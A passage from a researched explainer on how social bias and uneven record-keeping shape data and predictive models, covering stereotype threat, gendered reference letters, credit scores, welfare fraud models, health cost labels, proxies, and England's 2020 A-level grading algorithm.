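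It is less clear what happens in the classroom. The Collège de France's *Gender inequalities in mathematics* (2025), a news item from the institution where one of the study's leaders teaches, attributes the gap to the start of formal maths teaching rather than to the gradual absorption of stereotypes. Both explanations could be true if children meet the stereotype in lessons. Martinot and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers underestimated girls' ability in maths and credited their progress to effort. They also found that the gap tended to be larger in classes where a boy had been the best pupil at the start, as social role theory would predict, but this effect was small and did not reach statistical significance every year. The national tests did not measure what teachers or pupils believed.

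### Stereotype threat after the replications

In the 1990s the psychologist Claude Steele and his colleagues proposed that expectations could affect test scores more directly. According to their theory of stereotype threat, the fear of confirming a bad stereotype about one's group may lower a person's score. The score would then understate what the person can do, and a calmer test could correct this measurement error.

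Large experiments have found that presenting a maths test as a measure of gender differences has almost no effect on women's scores. A well-known 2005 study by Johns, Schmader and Martens, which included 45 women, had reported that it lowered women's scores by 0.82 standard deviations. Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026) describe eight repetitions of the experiment in *Registered Replication Report*, with 1,502 participants, 822 of them women. The effect on women was 0.006 standard deviations, and the data are hard to reconcile with an effect above 0.15.

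In *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts tested 2,064 Dutch secondary school pupils and found no effect of stereotype threat on girls' mathematics scores. Dolan (2019) reports in *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat* that a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, put the effects between negligible and small.

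Mary Murphy, a psychologist who has studied stereotype threat for more than 20 years, defends the theory in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She argues that the threat is the worry itself, which may or may not lower a score, and that worry lowers scores only on hard tests with something at stake. She adds that stereotypes about women and maths may have weakened since the 1990s, and that a forthcoming meta-analysis finds more lasting effects for Black test-takers. A critic commented on her article that Steele's original definition concerned the risk of confirming the stereotype, so a theory of worry alone is a different theory.

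The worry may well be real and unpleasant, but a company or university that uses maths scores has little reason to think that rewording the instructions would correct women's results. In the eight repetitions, women scored 0.37 standard deviations below men overall, and the threatening instructions explained none of that gap. The experiments cannot rule out pressure that was present under both sets of instructions. If there was no such pressure, the scores reflect differences in skill that arose before the test, which would be life's bias if men and women start with equal potential.

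### "Brilliant" men and "hardworking" women

Judgements by other people are easier to study, because a researcher can change only the candidate's name. Hochleitner and colleagues combined experiments of this kind with nearly 9,000 real letters of recommendation for about 2,900 young economists. They sorted the letters by the words in the final paragraph. "Ability" letters stressed talent, "grindstone" letters stressed hard work, and the rest stressed both or neither.

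About 25% of all letters stressed ability and 20% stressed hard work ("grindstone" letters). Women were 3.5 percentage points less likely than comparable men to receive an ability letter and 2.8 points more likely to receive a grindstone letter. The pattern was clearest in letters from senior economists. Among candidates who found academic jobs, women whose letters stressed neither quality were about 11 points more likely than men with similar letters to join one of the top 200 institutions. Women with grindstone letters had no such advantage. But real candidates differ in ways that a CV does not show, so the letters may partly describe those differences.

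In the first experiment, 1,020 academic economists considered an invented candidate called either Julia or Thomas. Some acted as recommenders and chose one of three letters, which were identical except for three sentences. Others acted as recruiters and said which letter would most likely persuade them to interview the candidate. Most recruiters chose the letter praising ability, 61% for Julia and 56% for Thomas. Praise for hard work was a weak recommendation for both, and somewhat weaker for Julia.

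Overall, the recommenders did not choose significantly different letters for Julia and Thomas. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Hochleitner and colleagues summarized the experiments as confirming that recommendations are gendered. In their August 2025 draft, they report two opposite patterns that cancel out. Economists who didn't know recent research on gender in their field were 14 percentage points less likely to give the ability letter to Julia than to Thomas, while those who knew it were 13 percentage points more likely to.

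In a second experiment, 100 candidates took quizzes and 1,918 other graduates recommended or hired them for small payments. The results split similarly between people who associated men with ability or women with effort and people who did not. Here the recommenders knew how well each candidate had done. Among those with stereotyped views, 69% gave an ability letter to a man who got seven out of ten answers right, while 35% gave one to a woman with the same score.

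Hochleitner and colleagues had not planned to compare people by their views, and some of the separate estimates are only weakly significant. The evidence for a difference between the two camps is stronger, and the difference appears in both experiments even though they measured views in different ways. This difference may also explain why the real letters showed a gap and the experiments did not. The people who write real letters are more often senior and male, and such economists were less likely to know the research.

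Most recommenders seem to have meant well, since they usually chose the letter they thought would work best. But some were wrong about which letter that was, and economists made this mistake more often about Julia. When Hochleitner and colleagues accounted for these beliefs, the gender differences in letter choice shrank and were no longer significant. Telling recommenders that ability letters work better for women too might therefore be an easy remedy, though these experiments did not test it.

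Matching the economists' letters with the recruiters' choices gives the difference in Julia's chances compared with Thomas's, in percentage points:

| Letters from | Direct part | Systemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommenders | +3.1 | −2.0 | +1.1 |
| Those who knew the research | +3.4 | +4.2 | +7.6 |
| Those who did not | +2.8 | −7.4 | −4.7 |

Hochleitner and colleagues interpret the positive direct part as a sign of efforts to hire more women, but the study's design does not quite show that. Each recruiter picked one of three letters for one candidate, so the direct part would be zero if all three letters were equally common. It is positive because ability letters were common and recruiters chose them more often for Julia. In a separate question, recruiters rated how likely they were to invite the candidate and gave Julia about half a point more out of ten, which is better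 evidence of a preference for women.

The systemic part is better supported because it follows from which letters people chose. But in the second experiment, the systemic part was slightly positive for women overall, so the harm depends on who writes the letters.

### When an average hides the pattern

Audits of real employers also show little sign of a general preference for men. In the 37 American experiments that Park and Oh pooled, men received about 5% fewer call-backs per application than women, a difference that could be due to chance. When they regrouped the data by occupation, the gap was about 7% and statistically significant.

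The average hides large differences between jobs. Men who applied for nursing jobs received less than half as many call-backs as women. Men appeared to do better in engineering and law, but there were too few applications for either result to be statistically significant by itself. The trend is clearer across all occupations. The more women already do a job, the more employers favour female applicants. Pay, prestige and the level of skill required made no significant difference. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, found the same pattern in more than 70 experiments from over 26 countries.

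Social role theory would predict this, since employers seem to prefer the kind of person they are used to seeing in the job. Park and Oh also mention statistical discrimination, in which employers who know little about an applicant rely on their beliefs about the average man or woman. Researchers cannot tell from a call-back which of these explains it. Either way, if employers prefer women as nurses and men as engineers, the average gender gap in call-backs can be close to zero while hiring still keeps nursing mostly female and engineering mostly male.

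White women had an advantage over white men in jobs held mostly by women, but Black women had no clear advantage over Black men. The estimates for Black applicants are imprecise, so the patterns for Black and white applicants may differ less than they appear to.

These results don't contradict the letter studies, since audits don't involve real referees. Audits also leave out everyone who decided not to apply.

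### From expectations to data

Social conditioning can stop people from applying for jobs, and this effect is the hardest to find because applications that are never made leave no record. Suppose 100 men and 100 women could do a job equally well, but only 60 of the men and 30 of the women apply. If the company hires one in ten applicants from each group, it hires six men and three women. Its hiring rates are equal, and nothing in its files explains why it employs twice as many men. A model trained on those files has no information about the 70 women who did not apply.

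A rating records a judgement as a number. A teacher who thinks a girl has succeeded by effort alone may give her a lower mark for promise than a boy with the same answers. Anyone who later uses that mark as a feature or label in a model treats the teacher's opinion as a fact about the girl. If the school also uses the mark to choose students for the advanced class, she may be left out and learn less, which can help make the low mark accurate.

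A recommendation letter can reflect a judgement shaped by social conditioning even if every statement in it is accurate. A referee may correctly describe a woman as extremely hardworking but weaken the recommendation by leaving out her other strengths. Checking the letter for false statements would not reveal the omission, and deleting her name would still leave a weaker recommendation.

Expectations also spread through ordinary text, even when its writers aren't assessing anyone. *The Brilliance–Belonging Model* (2025), a review of research on education, reports that studies using several methods, including automated analysis of language, have found brilliance more strongly associated with men, white people and the well-off than with other groups. Even neutral-sounding phrases may contribute. In *Maladaptive but malleable*, Wang, Cardarelli and colleagues tested whether describing scientists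 as a special kind of person, without mentioning gender, encourages stereotypes about gender and science among 872 children aged four and five. Developers train language models on books, news stories and web pages, which contain many such phrases.

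## Why do records describe some groups worse than others?

Institutions keep records of the people they deal with. A bank records the loans it makes, a welfare office notes each appointment, and a hospital sends a bill for each treatment. How much of a person's life is recorded depends on which institutions they deal with, and that depends heavily on money. A lender has almost no history to assess for someone who has never had a loan, while someone who lives on benefits may have a file that covers debts, relationships and flatmates. Even a complete file can mislead. Hospital bills, for example, show the care a patient received rather than the care they needed.

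Most of these are measurement problems, and so count as statistical bias, but they come from unequal resources. More data fixes some of them but not others.

### Thin credit files

An American credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt, usually within the next two years. Lenders depend on it, and many landlords, insurers and employers use it too. The score is based on a file of past and present loans, so people who have borrowed little have either no file or a "thin" one, with few accounts or only a few years of history.

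In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, estimated that 25.9 million American adults had no credit record in December 2010. The figure became a standard reference, but *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) corrected it to 13.5 million, about half the original estimate. The bureau had used a sample that, unknown to its researchers, left out people whose files held only closed accounts, debts in collection or postponed student loans. It had also made a smaller error in the other direction by counting people as having a record when their file showed only that a lender had once looked them up.

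| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| A record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| A record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction mostly moved people from the first row to the second, because they had a record but it was too old or too sparse to produce a score. The two groups look much alike to a lender who relies on scores, and their combined share of adults fell only from 19.3% to 18.4%. The bureau's earlier research found that people without scores were concentrated among the young, the poor and minorities. Kambara and Luce leave checking that pattern against the corrected data to later work.

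### What a noisy score costs

Even when people have a credit score, it may predict badly. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million people to other data, including estimates of their income and race, and examined how well a widely used score predicted default among mortgage applicants. Researchers can see whether a borrower repaid a mortgage, but not whether a rejected applicant would have done so, a problem known as selective labels. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants, approved or not, fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, in the following two years.

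The main measure of accuracy was the chance that the score ranks an applicant who later defaulted as riskier than one who did not. Statisticians call this the area under the curve, or AUC. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

Credit files with few accounts were a large part of the reason. Scores had an accuracy of 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen accounts but 0.72 for people with one or two, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have so few. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before or had held only one kind of loan. Together, these differences in the files explained about half of the accuracy gap.

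The scoring formula doesn't seem to explain the gap. American law keeps race out of credit scores, so lenders have to use one formula for everybody, and it may suit the majority best. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 items from each file. They tried building a separate model for each group and, in another test, giving the smaller groups more weight. Neither change made any real difference, apparently because the same items predicted default in much the same way in every group. Adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit files often omit, didn't narrow the gap either.

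The unexplained half of the gap was mainly among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspect that unstable incomes are one cause. If minority and low-income workers more often lose their pay without warning, their first default would be harder to predict, even from complete records.

A noisy score isn't necessarily a low one, so it may seem odd that noise should cost a group loans. The reason is that a careful lender gives a noisy score less weight and relies more on what it knows about the average applicant. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, with only one score, the lender's estimate of an applicant's reliability is

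x = w·s + (1 − w)·μ

where s is the score, μ is the average for the applicant's group, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the precision of the score.

Suppose a group's average is 50, the lender approves anyone it estimates at 60 or more, and an applicant scores 70. If the score is precise and gets a weight of 0.8, the lender's estimate is 66 and the applicant gets the loan. If the score is noisy and gets a weight of 0.4, the estimate is 58 and the applicant is rejected; approval would take a score of 75. In a group whose average is above the cut-off, noise instead helps weak applicants, because the lender's estimate stays closer to the average. Banks approved only about 35% of minority applicants, compared with more than half of the others, so noise mostly harmed minority applicants.

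Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. If their scores were equally precise, minority applicants' approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of that gain would come from fewer rejections of people whose true risk was low enough for a loan. The approval rate of low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because banks with better scores would also reject some high-risk applicants they now approve by mistake.

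These results assume that all the extra noise can be removed, but better files could not remove any part that comes from unstable incomes. The results also leave in place the differences in actual risk between groups, which have separate causes in jobs and wages.

All of this can happen without prejudice at the bank. Regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. The extra loans go to people the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. Blattner and Nelson estimated that 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of other borrowers defaulted on these loans, which is roughly what one would expect if banks held both groups to the same standard.

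Still, two applicants with the same score got different answers in the example above. If the lender discounts a score because the applicant's file is short, the disparity is systemic to the extent that earlier discrimination kept the file short. If the lender treats the applicant's race as a sign that the score is noisy, it discriminates directly.

### Can a better formula make up for a thin file?

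Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, dispute Blattner and Nelson's conclusion that more advanced prediction could not fix the problem. They trained a machine learning model on the files of a million American households, using only information that the law allows in a credit score. Its accuracy was about 0.91 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, compared with 0.85 for a conventional score. The improvement was greatest for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and it usually ranked them as safer than the conventional score did.

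They attribute this to how conventional scores weight different factors. The length of a person's credit history accounts for 15% of the variation in conventional scores but only 8% in their model, which also gives less weight to applications for new credit. A young borrower looking for a first loan gets a lower conventional score both for having a short history and for applying for new credit, although neither is strongly associated with default.

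Both studies can be largely right. Blattner and Nelson's models were about as accurate as the commercial score, so their tests show that fitting such models group by group doesn't help. Albanesi and Vamossy made more accurate predictions from similar files. But Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied anyone with a credit record. Albanesi and Vamossy's data also included postcodes but not race, so their results for minorities are less direct. A better formula can stop penalising people for a short credit history, but it still can't take account of payments that nobody recorded.

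Adding more minority borrowers to the training data would therefore do little, but adding more entries to each borrower's file would help. People fill a credit file by borrowing, yet lenders hesitate to lend to people with thin files. Recording payments that people already make, such as repayments of informal loans, would add entries without requiring them to get a new loan.

### More records of the poor

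A family with few bank records may have many welfare records. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied automated systems in welfare, homeless services and child protection, and argued that they often reproduce the disadvantages of the people they are supposed to serve. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a study of how New York City handles complaints, cites her term for this, the "digital poorhouse".

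One of Eubanks's cases was the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model used in Pennsylvania to screen reports of child mistreatment. She objected that it relied on data collected only about families who use public services, and so singled out poor families for scrutiny.

*The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) explains how government records can describe some groups less completely than others. American government agencies routinely hold medical claims for people on public insurance but not for people with private insurance. If a parent has had mental health treatment through a private insurer, the government's file shows zero treatments instead of a blank, so an analyst has no warning that data is missing and can't distinguish this parent from one who had no treatment.

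Suppose an agency has files on 100 poor and 100 rich families. In each group, 20 families have a parent who has had treatment. The risk of a bad outcome is 30% for those families and 10% for the rest, whatever their income. The files record treatment only for the 20 poor families. The other 180 families are all recorded as untreated, and their average risk is 12.2% because they include the 20 rich families with a treated parent. A model trained on these files gives the 20 poor families a score of 30% and the 20 equally risky rich families a score of 12.2%. If the agency investigates every family with a score above 20%, it investigates 20 poor families and no rich ones.

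The model in this example also underestimates how much treatment matters. The real difference in risk is 20 percentage points, but the difference in the files is 17.8. Akpinar and colleagues prove that in a linear model this kind of under-reporting shrinks the weight of the affected feature, and that more under-reporting shrinks it further, provided the feature is equally common in both groups. In their experiments, using the correct weights sometimes gave less fair results than using the shrunken ones, presumably because the correct weights apply in full only to people whose treatments are on file.

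Under-reporting usually widened the gap between groups in the real data that Akpinar and colleagues examined, though in theory it can also narrow the gap. Adding more public records would worsen the imbalance. Adding records of private care would correct it, but only by exposing more families to the same scrutiny.

Heavy policing has a similar effect. If 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit the same offence, and the police catch 30 in one and 10 in the other, the first neighbourhood has three times as many criminal records. A court's risk model may use past arrests to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Heavy patrols inflate both past and new arrests, so the model can appear accurate when it is partly predicting where the police will be. Another ten years of arrests under the same patrols would show the same three-to-one ratio.

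The harm from an adverse record also depends on how long the record stays in use. Mitchell and colleagues note that American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and that one pretrial risk tool ignores missed court dates after a set period. The old entry may be accurate in both cases, so whoever sets the time limit is deciding how long it is fair to hold the past against someone.

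### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which people on welfare to investigate for fraud. The model used 315 pieces of information about each of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients to produce a risk score. Each year the city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 on average. Some only had to show bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes who reportedly sorted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

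Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code, as well as training data that the city had disclosed by accident. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, explain what they found. Several inputs tracked poverty closely:

- how many days the person had had financial problems
- how many people shared the home, which is often a sign that someone can't afford to rent alone
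- which district the person lived in

Other inputs covered drug problems, knowledge of Dutch, and case workers' opinions, including comments on people's appearance.

The journalists first compared real groups and found that people with financial problems were more than twice as likely as others to score in the highest tenth. To isolate the effect of one characteristic, they then made copies of the whole dataset and changed only that characteristic. When everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch.

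The two tests gave quite different results for some groups. Parents appeared among the high scorers 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers. But when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the parents' higher risk scores came through other inputs. Small effects could also add up. The model flagged a typical migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

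Even missing information could raise a person's risk score. Case workers commented less often on the attitude of people with weak Dutch, and in the journalists' profile of a migrant worker, the missing comment raised the score slightly.

The model was trained on records of people the city had already investigated. Rotterdam had picked some of them at random and others because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, yet age was by far the most important input. More files on young people would have helped only if they came from random checks, because files from tips and campaigns would have repeated whatever had drawn suspicion to those people.

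The journalists could not tell whether poorer recipients really broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the labels. Even the labels would not have shown why people broke the rules. Dutch law requires people on welfare to report changes in their finances and living situation, and the city counted failures to do so as "illegality". Someone whose flatmates, address and working hours keep changing has more to report and more chances to forget something. A higher rate of violations among such people could be accurate and still have more to do with unstable lives than with dishonesty.

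By the city's evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random. Rotterdam changed the inputs four times before suspending the model. It accepted the journalists' overall findings and concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. City staff had written code to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city told Lighthouse Reports that they had never run it.

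### When cost stands in for illness

Hospitals and insurers often want to find the patients who most need extra care. Nobody records need directly, but every treatment produces a bill, so cost is a convenient label for need. That label is misleading when some patients have trouble getting treatment.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other has worse access to doctors and costs $6,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will give the first patient a much higher score, and a programme for everyone above $8,000 will leave the second patient out. The second patient would have to be considerably sicker to get the same score as the first. When two groups differ in this way, patients in the group with worse access are sicker than patients in the other group with the same score. Comparing predicted costs with actual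 costs would show no error in either group.

Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in a widely used American health model in 2019. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022), the model used patients' expected cost to estimate how sick they were likely to be. Black patients generally cost less because they faced more barriers to care, including discrimination and distrust of the health system. They made up 17.7% of the patients the model selected for extra help, but would have made up 46.5% if the bias had been corrected.

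More billing data would have made the predictions of cost more accurate, but it would not have changed the relation between cost and illness. The same model might suit an insurer planning next year's budget, because the insurer wants to predict cost.

Replacing cost as the label helps only if the new label depends less on access to care. The number of diagnosed illnesses reflects need more closely than cost does, but patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) notes that medical data miss illness among people who receive poor care or have trouble getting any. A blood test given to everyone would avoid the problem, but hospitals rarely have results for a whole population, and no single test measures overall health.

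### Whether, or how much?

Labels can also differ in what they measure. Governments use predictive models to choose which tax returns to audit. An agency could train such a model to predict either whether a return contains an error or how much money the error leaves unreported.

In a hypothetical example, 100 low earners claim a complicated tax credit and 100 other taxpayers own businesses. Among the low earners, 30 have each made a $500 mistake. Among the business owners, 15 have each underpaid by $10,000. A model that predicts errors will rate the low earners as twice as risky, at 30% against 15%. A model that predicts unpaid tax will rate the business owners as ten times as important, at an average of $1,500 against $150. Both models are accurate and use the same returns. If one racial group has more low earners and another has more business owners, the choice of what to predict will also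 change how often the tax agency audits each group.

More tax returns would make both predictions more accurate, but the choice between them would still depend on the agency's purpose. An agency that wants to recover the most money has reason to predict amounts, while one that wants to correct as many returns as possible has reason to predict errors. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about colleges, which may be tempted to admit the applicants likely to get the best grades, although good grades are only part of the purpose of higher education.

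### Too few people or the wrong label?

Ceccon and colleagues deliberately altered seven datasets, including records of loans, employment and skin disease, to compare how missing records and faulty labels affect models. In some tests they removed part or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept the group but changed some of its labels from a good outcome to a bad one. They then tested each model on unaltered data.

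Removing people from the data did less harm than much of the research on fairness suggests. Wrong labels could do far more harm, especially when other features revealed who belonged to the group. The smaller harm from removal makes sense if the features predict the outcome in much the same way for everyone, as Blattner and Nelson found with credit files, because a model can then learn a usable rule for one group from another group's records. A model trained on wrong labels instead learns that members of the group do badly, and it can use the other features to identify them and predict bad outcomes for them.

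The experiment treats the original labels as correct, but some may not be. One of the seven datasets records whether defendants reoffended, which researchers commonly measure by new arrests. The data used as the unbiased test may therefore have reflected uneven policing from the start.

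## Does a model trained on biased data inherit the bias?

When a model is trained on records of past discrimination, the common warning "bias in, bias out" holds if the labels are prejudiced judgements, because a model that predicts those judgements well will repeat them. But discrimination can also determine whose outcomes are recorded, which can make a model more lenient towards the group discriminated against.

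### Why deleting race or sex changes so little

One precaution is to leave race and sex out of the features, which *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) calls "blindness". A blind model gives the same score to any two people whose files are otherwise identical, so it rules out direct discrimination. It can still produce a large disparity, because other features carry much of the same information.

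Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, warned that software built to find useful patterns in data will sometimes find patterns of past exclusion, even if no programmer intends it. They gave an example in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), which they prepared for the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. If an employer has consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions may learn to reject women or Black applicants.

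A single feature can carry a manager's prejudice into a model, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, all equally able to do them, and a prejudiced manager hires 50 from A and 20 from B. The manager ignores addresses, but 80 of the As and 20 of the Bs live in the west of the city, and everyone else lives in the east. A model trained to predict the manager's decisions from addresses alone will use data in which 44 of the 100 western applicants got jobs, compared with 26 of the 100 eastern ones.

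If the company now hires everyone who scores above 35%, it hires all 80 As and 20 Bs in the west and nobody from the east. The gap between the groups was 30 percentage points under the manager and is 60 under the blind model. Even if the company had only 70 jobs, as before, and drew lots among the western applicants, it would hire about 56 As and 14 Bs.

The address in this example matters only as a proxy for the group, but many real features are partly proxies and partly useful. Evolv, a company that made hiring software, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of whether an employee would quit. It dropped the feature because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must correlate with race before an employer should worry, or how useful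 it must be to justify keeping it. Deleting every suspect feature may also be impossible. Yang and Dobbie, two Harvard professors, allow for the possibility that all of a model's inputs are correlated with race.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), who teach law, expect proxies to become a bigger problem as AI improves and datasets grow. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, found less support for this than they had expected. They used a model to predict the race of about 5.2 million American patients, whose medical records listed it, from name and address. Then they added more than 1,000 other features from the records, such as diagnoses, allergies and insurance plans. The extra features improved the predictions very little, and many were still wrong.

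That comparison measures what medical records add to names and addresses, which most decision models don't use. Some kinds of data also reveal more about race than lists of diagnoses do. Cheng and colleagues cite one study in which models identified patients' race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. In another, models distinguished Black from white patients from their doctors' notes with an AUC of up to 0.83, although more than 40 doctors who read the same notes could not.

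A model can produce a large disparity between groups without reliably identifying which group each person belongs to. In the example above, guessing the group from the address would be wrong for one applicant in five.

### England's A-level algorithm

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. Many 18-year-olds in England needed A-level grades to get into university, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and rank pupils within each subject. The teachers' optimistic estimates would have raised the share of grades at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7% in a year, but ministers wanted results to stay close to those of earlier years.

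Ofqual therefore calculated most grades from each school's past results. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives the formula for the share of a school's pupils who would get grade k or better in a subject:

P(k) = c(k) + r · (q(k) − p(k))

Here c(k) is the share of pupils who got that grade or better at the same school in the previous three years. Given exam results at 16 and the national pattern, q(k) is the share expected for this year's pupils and p(k) is the share expected for their predecessors. The weight r is the proportion of pupils for whom those earlier results were available.

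Ofqual works through a school with 35 pupils in a subject. In the previous three years, 42.7% of its pupils had got a B or better. This year's pupils had done slightly better at 16, with an expected share of 43.7% compared with 38.3% for their predecessors, and r was 0.89. The formula gives 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or 47.5%. The 17 pupils at the top of the teachers' ranking therefore got at least a B, and the 18th got a C. The pupil in last place got a U, which is a fail, because a few earlier pupils had failed. (A final step could move pupils near a boundary to keep the national totals in line.)

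This calculation used the teachers' ranking of pupils but not the grades they had estimated. A pupil's own results at 16 counted only as part of the group's. So if nobody at a school had received the top grade in three years, and the new pupils had done no better at 16 than the earlier ones, even a brilliant pupil ranked first would not be in line for it.

Results for whole social groups looked much as they had before. In *Annex Q* (2020), the regulator Ofqual divided pupils into three groups of roughly equal size using a measure of deprivation.

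| Grade and group | 2019 results | Teachers' estimates, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or better, most deprived third | 20.0% | 31.4% | 21.0% |
| A or better, least deprived third | 27.6% | 39.7% | 28.3% |
| C or better, most deprived third | 72.6% | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| C or better, least deprived third | 80.3% | 89.3% | 81.0% |

The gap between better-off and disadvantaged pupils at A or better was 7.6 percentage points in 2019 and 7.3 in the calculated grades, though the teachers' estimates would have widened it slightly. At C or better, the gap fell from 7.7 points to 6.4, and the teachers' estimates would have cut it to 4.3. The teachers weren't necessarily fairer, because better-off pupils had less room to rise at grade C, and Ofqual cites research in which teachers overestimated disadvantaged pupils' grades more than others'.

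Ofqual concluded that its method had not introduced bias. The figures fit that conclusion, but they also show that the model passed on almost all of an existing inequality. If unequal schooling caused the gap in earlier exam results, it also affected the grades of pupils who never sat an exam. Even when a group's average stayed the same, a strong pupil at a school with weak past results could still be disadvantaged, because an exam would have given that pupil a chance to do better than the school's record.

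One part of the method, the exception for small classes, did change how types of school compared. The results of a few past pupils are a poor guide to those of the next few, so Ofqual used teachers' estimates alone for very small classes and gave them some weight for classes of up to about 15. It based class size on an average of that year's entry and the entries of earlier years. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, but by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Class size probably explains much of the difference, because small classes kept their teachers' optimistic grades. The exception was statistically sensible and applied to every school, but schools with more money can afford smaller classes.

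The calculation lowered 39% of the teachers' grades. In *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, Ofqual acknowledges that the process did not win public confidence, and the policy changed that August. Pupils received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

### What a cut-off does to a gap

A model can also turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in decisions. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves (normal distributions) of the same width, and the groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart. A cut-off at the higher group's average passes half of that group. The same cut-off is half a standard deviation above the other group's average, so it passes only about 31% of them. The stricter the cut-off, the larger the ratio:

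| Higher-scoring group passing | Other group passing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 31% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 4.2 |

The ratio grows because bell curves fall away faster and faster towards their ends, and a strict cut-off lies further out on the lower group's curve. The difference in percentage points, however, falls from 19 points in the second row to less than one in the last. An employer who hires one applicant in a hundred could therefore correctly report a gap of under one point, while a critic could correctly report that the higher-scoring group was four times as likely to be hired. With the lenient cut-off in the top row, the pass rates are close, but the lower-scoring group fails more than twice as often (22% against 10%).

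Real scores don't always follow a bell curve. In Martinot and colleagues' study of French schoolchildren, boys led girls in maths by 0.22 standard deviations after a year at school. If boys' and girls' scores had followed equally wide bell curves, that lead would have put about 1.6 boys in the top 5% for every girl. The actual ratio was 2.33, so the boys' scores must have been more spread out at the top. A model that selected only the best pupils would therefore magnify the gap more than the averages suggest.

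None of this requires an error in the scores or a prejudiced programmer, and a human who applied a fixed standard would get the same result.

### When more bias produces a more lenient model

In the examples so far, the model has repeated or enlarged the gap in its data. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) describes conditions under which the opposite happens. Its main example is a police officer who decides which pedestrians to search for contraband, such as drugs or weapons.

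They make three main assumptions. Labels are selective, because nobody learns whether a person was carrying contraband unless the officer searches them. The officer is prejudiced in a particular sense, which economists call taste-based discrimination, and so is willing to search Black pedestrians at a lower level of suspicion than white ones. And the officer sees things that never enter the file, such as how a person behaved. In their notation, the officer searches when

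E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

The left side is the probability that the person is carrying contraband (Y), given the recorded features X, the unrecorded information U and the person's race R, which is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones. The cost of a search is c, and τ measures the strength of the prejudice.

A model trained on a biased officer's searches can predict a lower risk for the targeted group than a model trained on an unbiased officer's searches. This effect is called bias reversal. Suppose half the people in a group have a 10% risk of carrying contraband and the other half have a 30% risk. Officers can see who belongs to which half, but the training data doesn't record it. An unbiased officer who searches anyone with a risk above 20% searches only the riskier half and finds contraband on 30% of them. A model trained on those searches predicts a 30% risk for everyone in the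 group, although the true average is 20%. An officer strongly biased against the group searches everyone in it and finds contraband on 20%, so a model trained on those searches predicts 20%.

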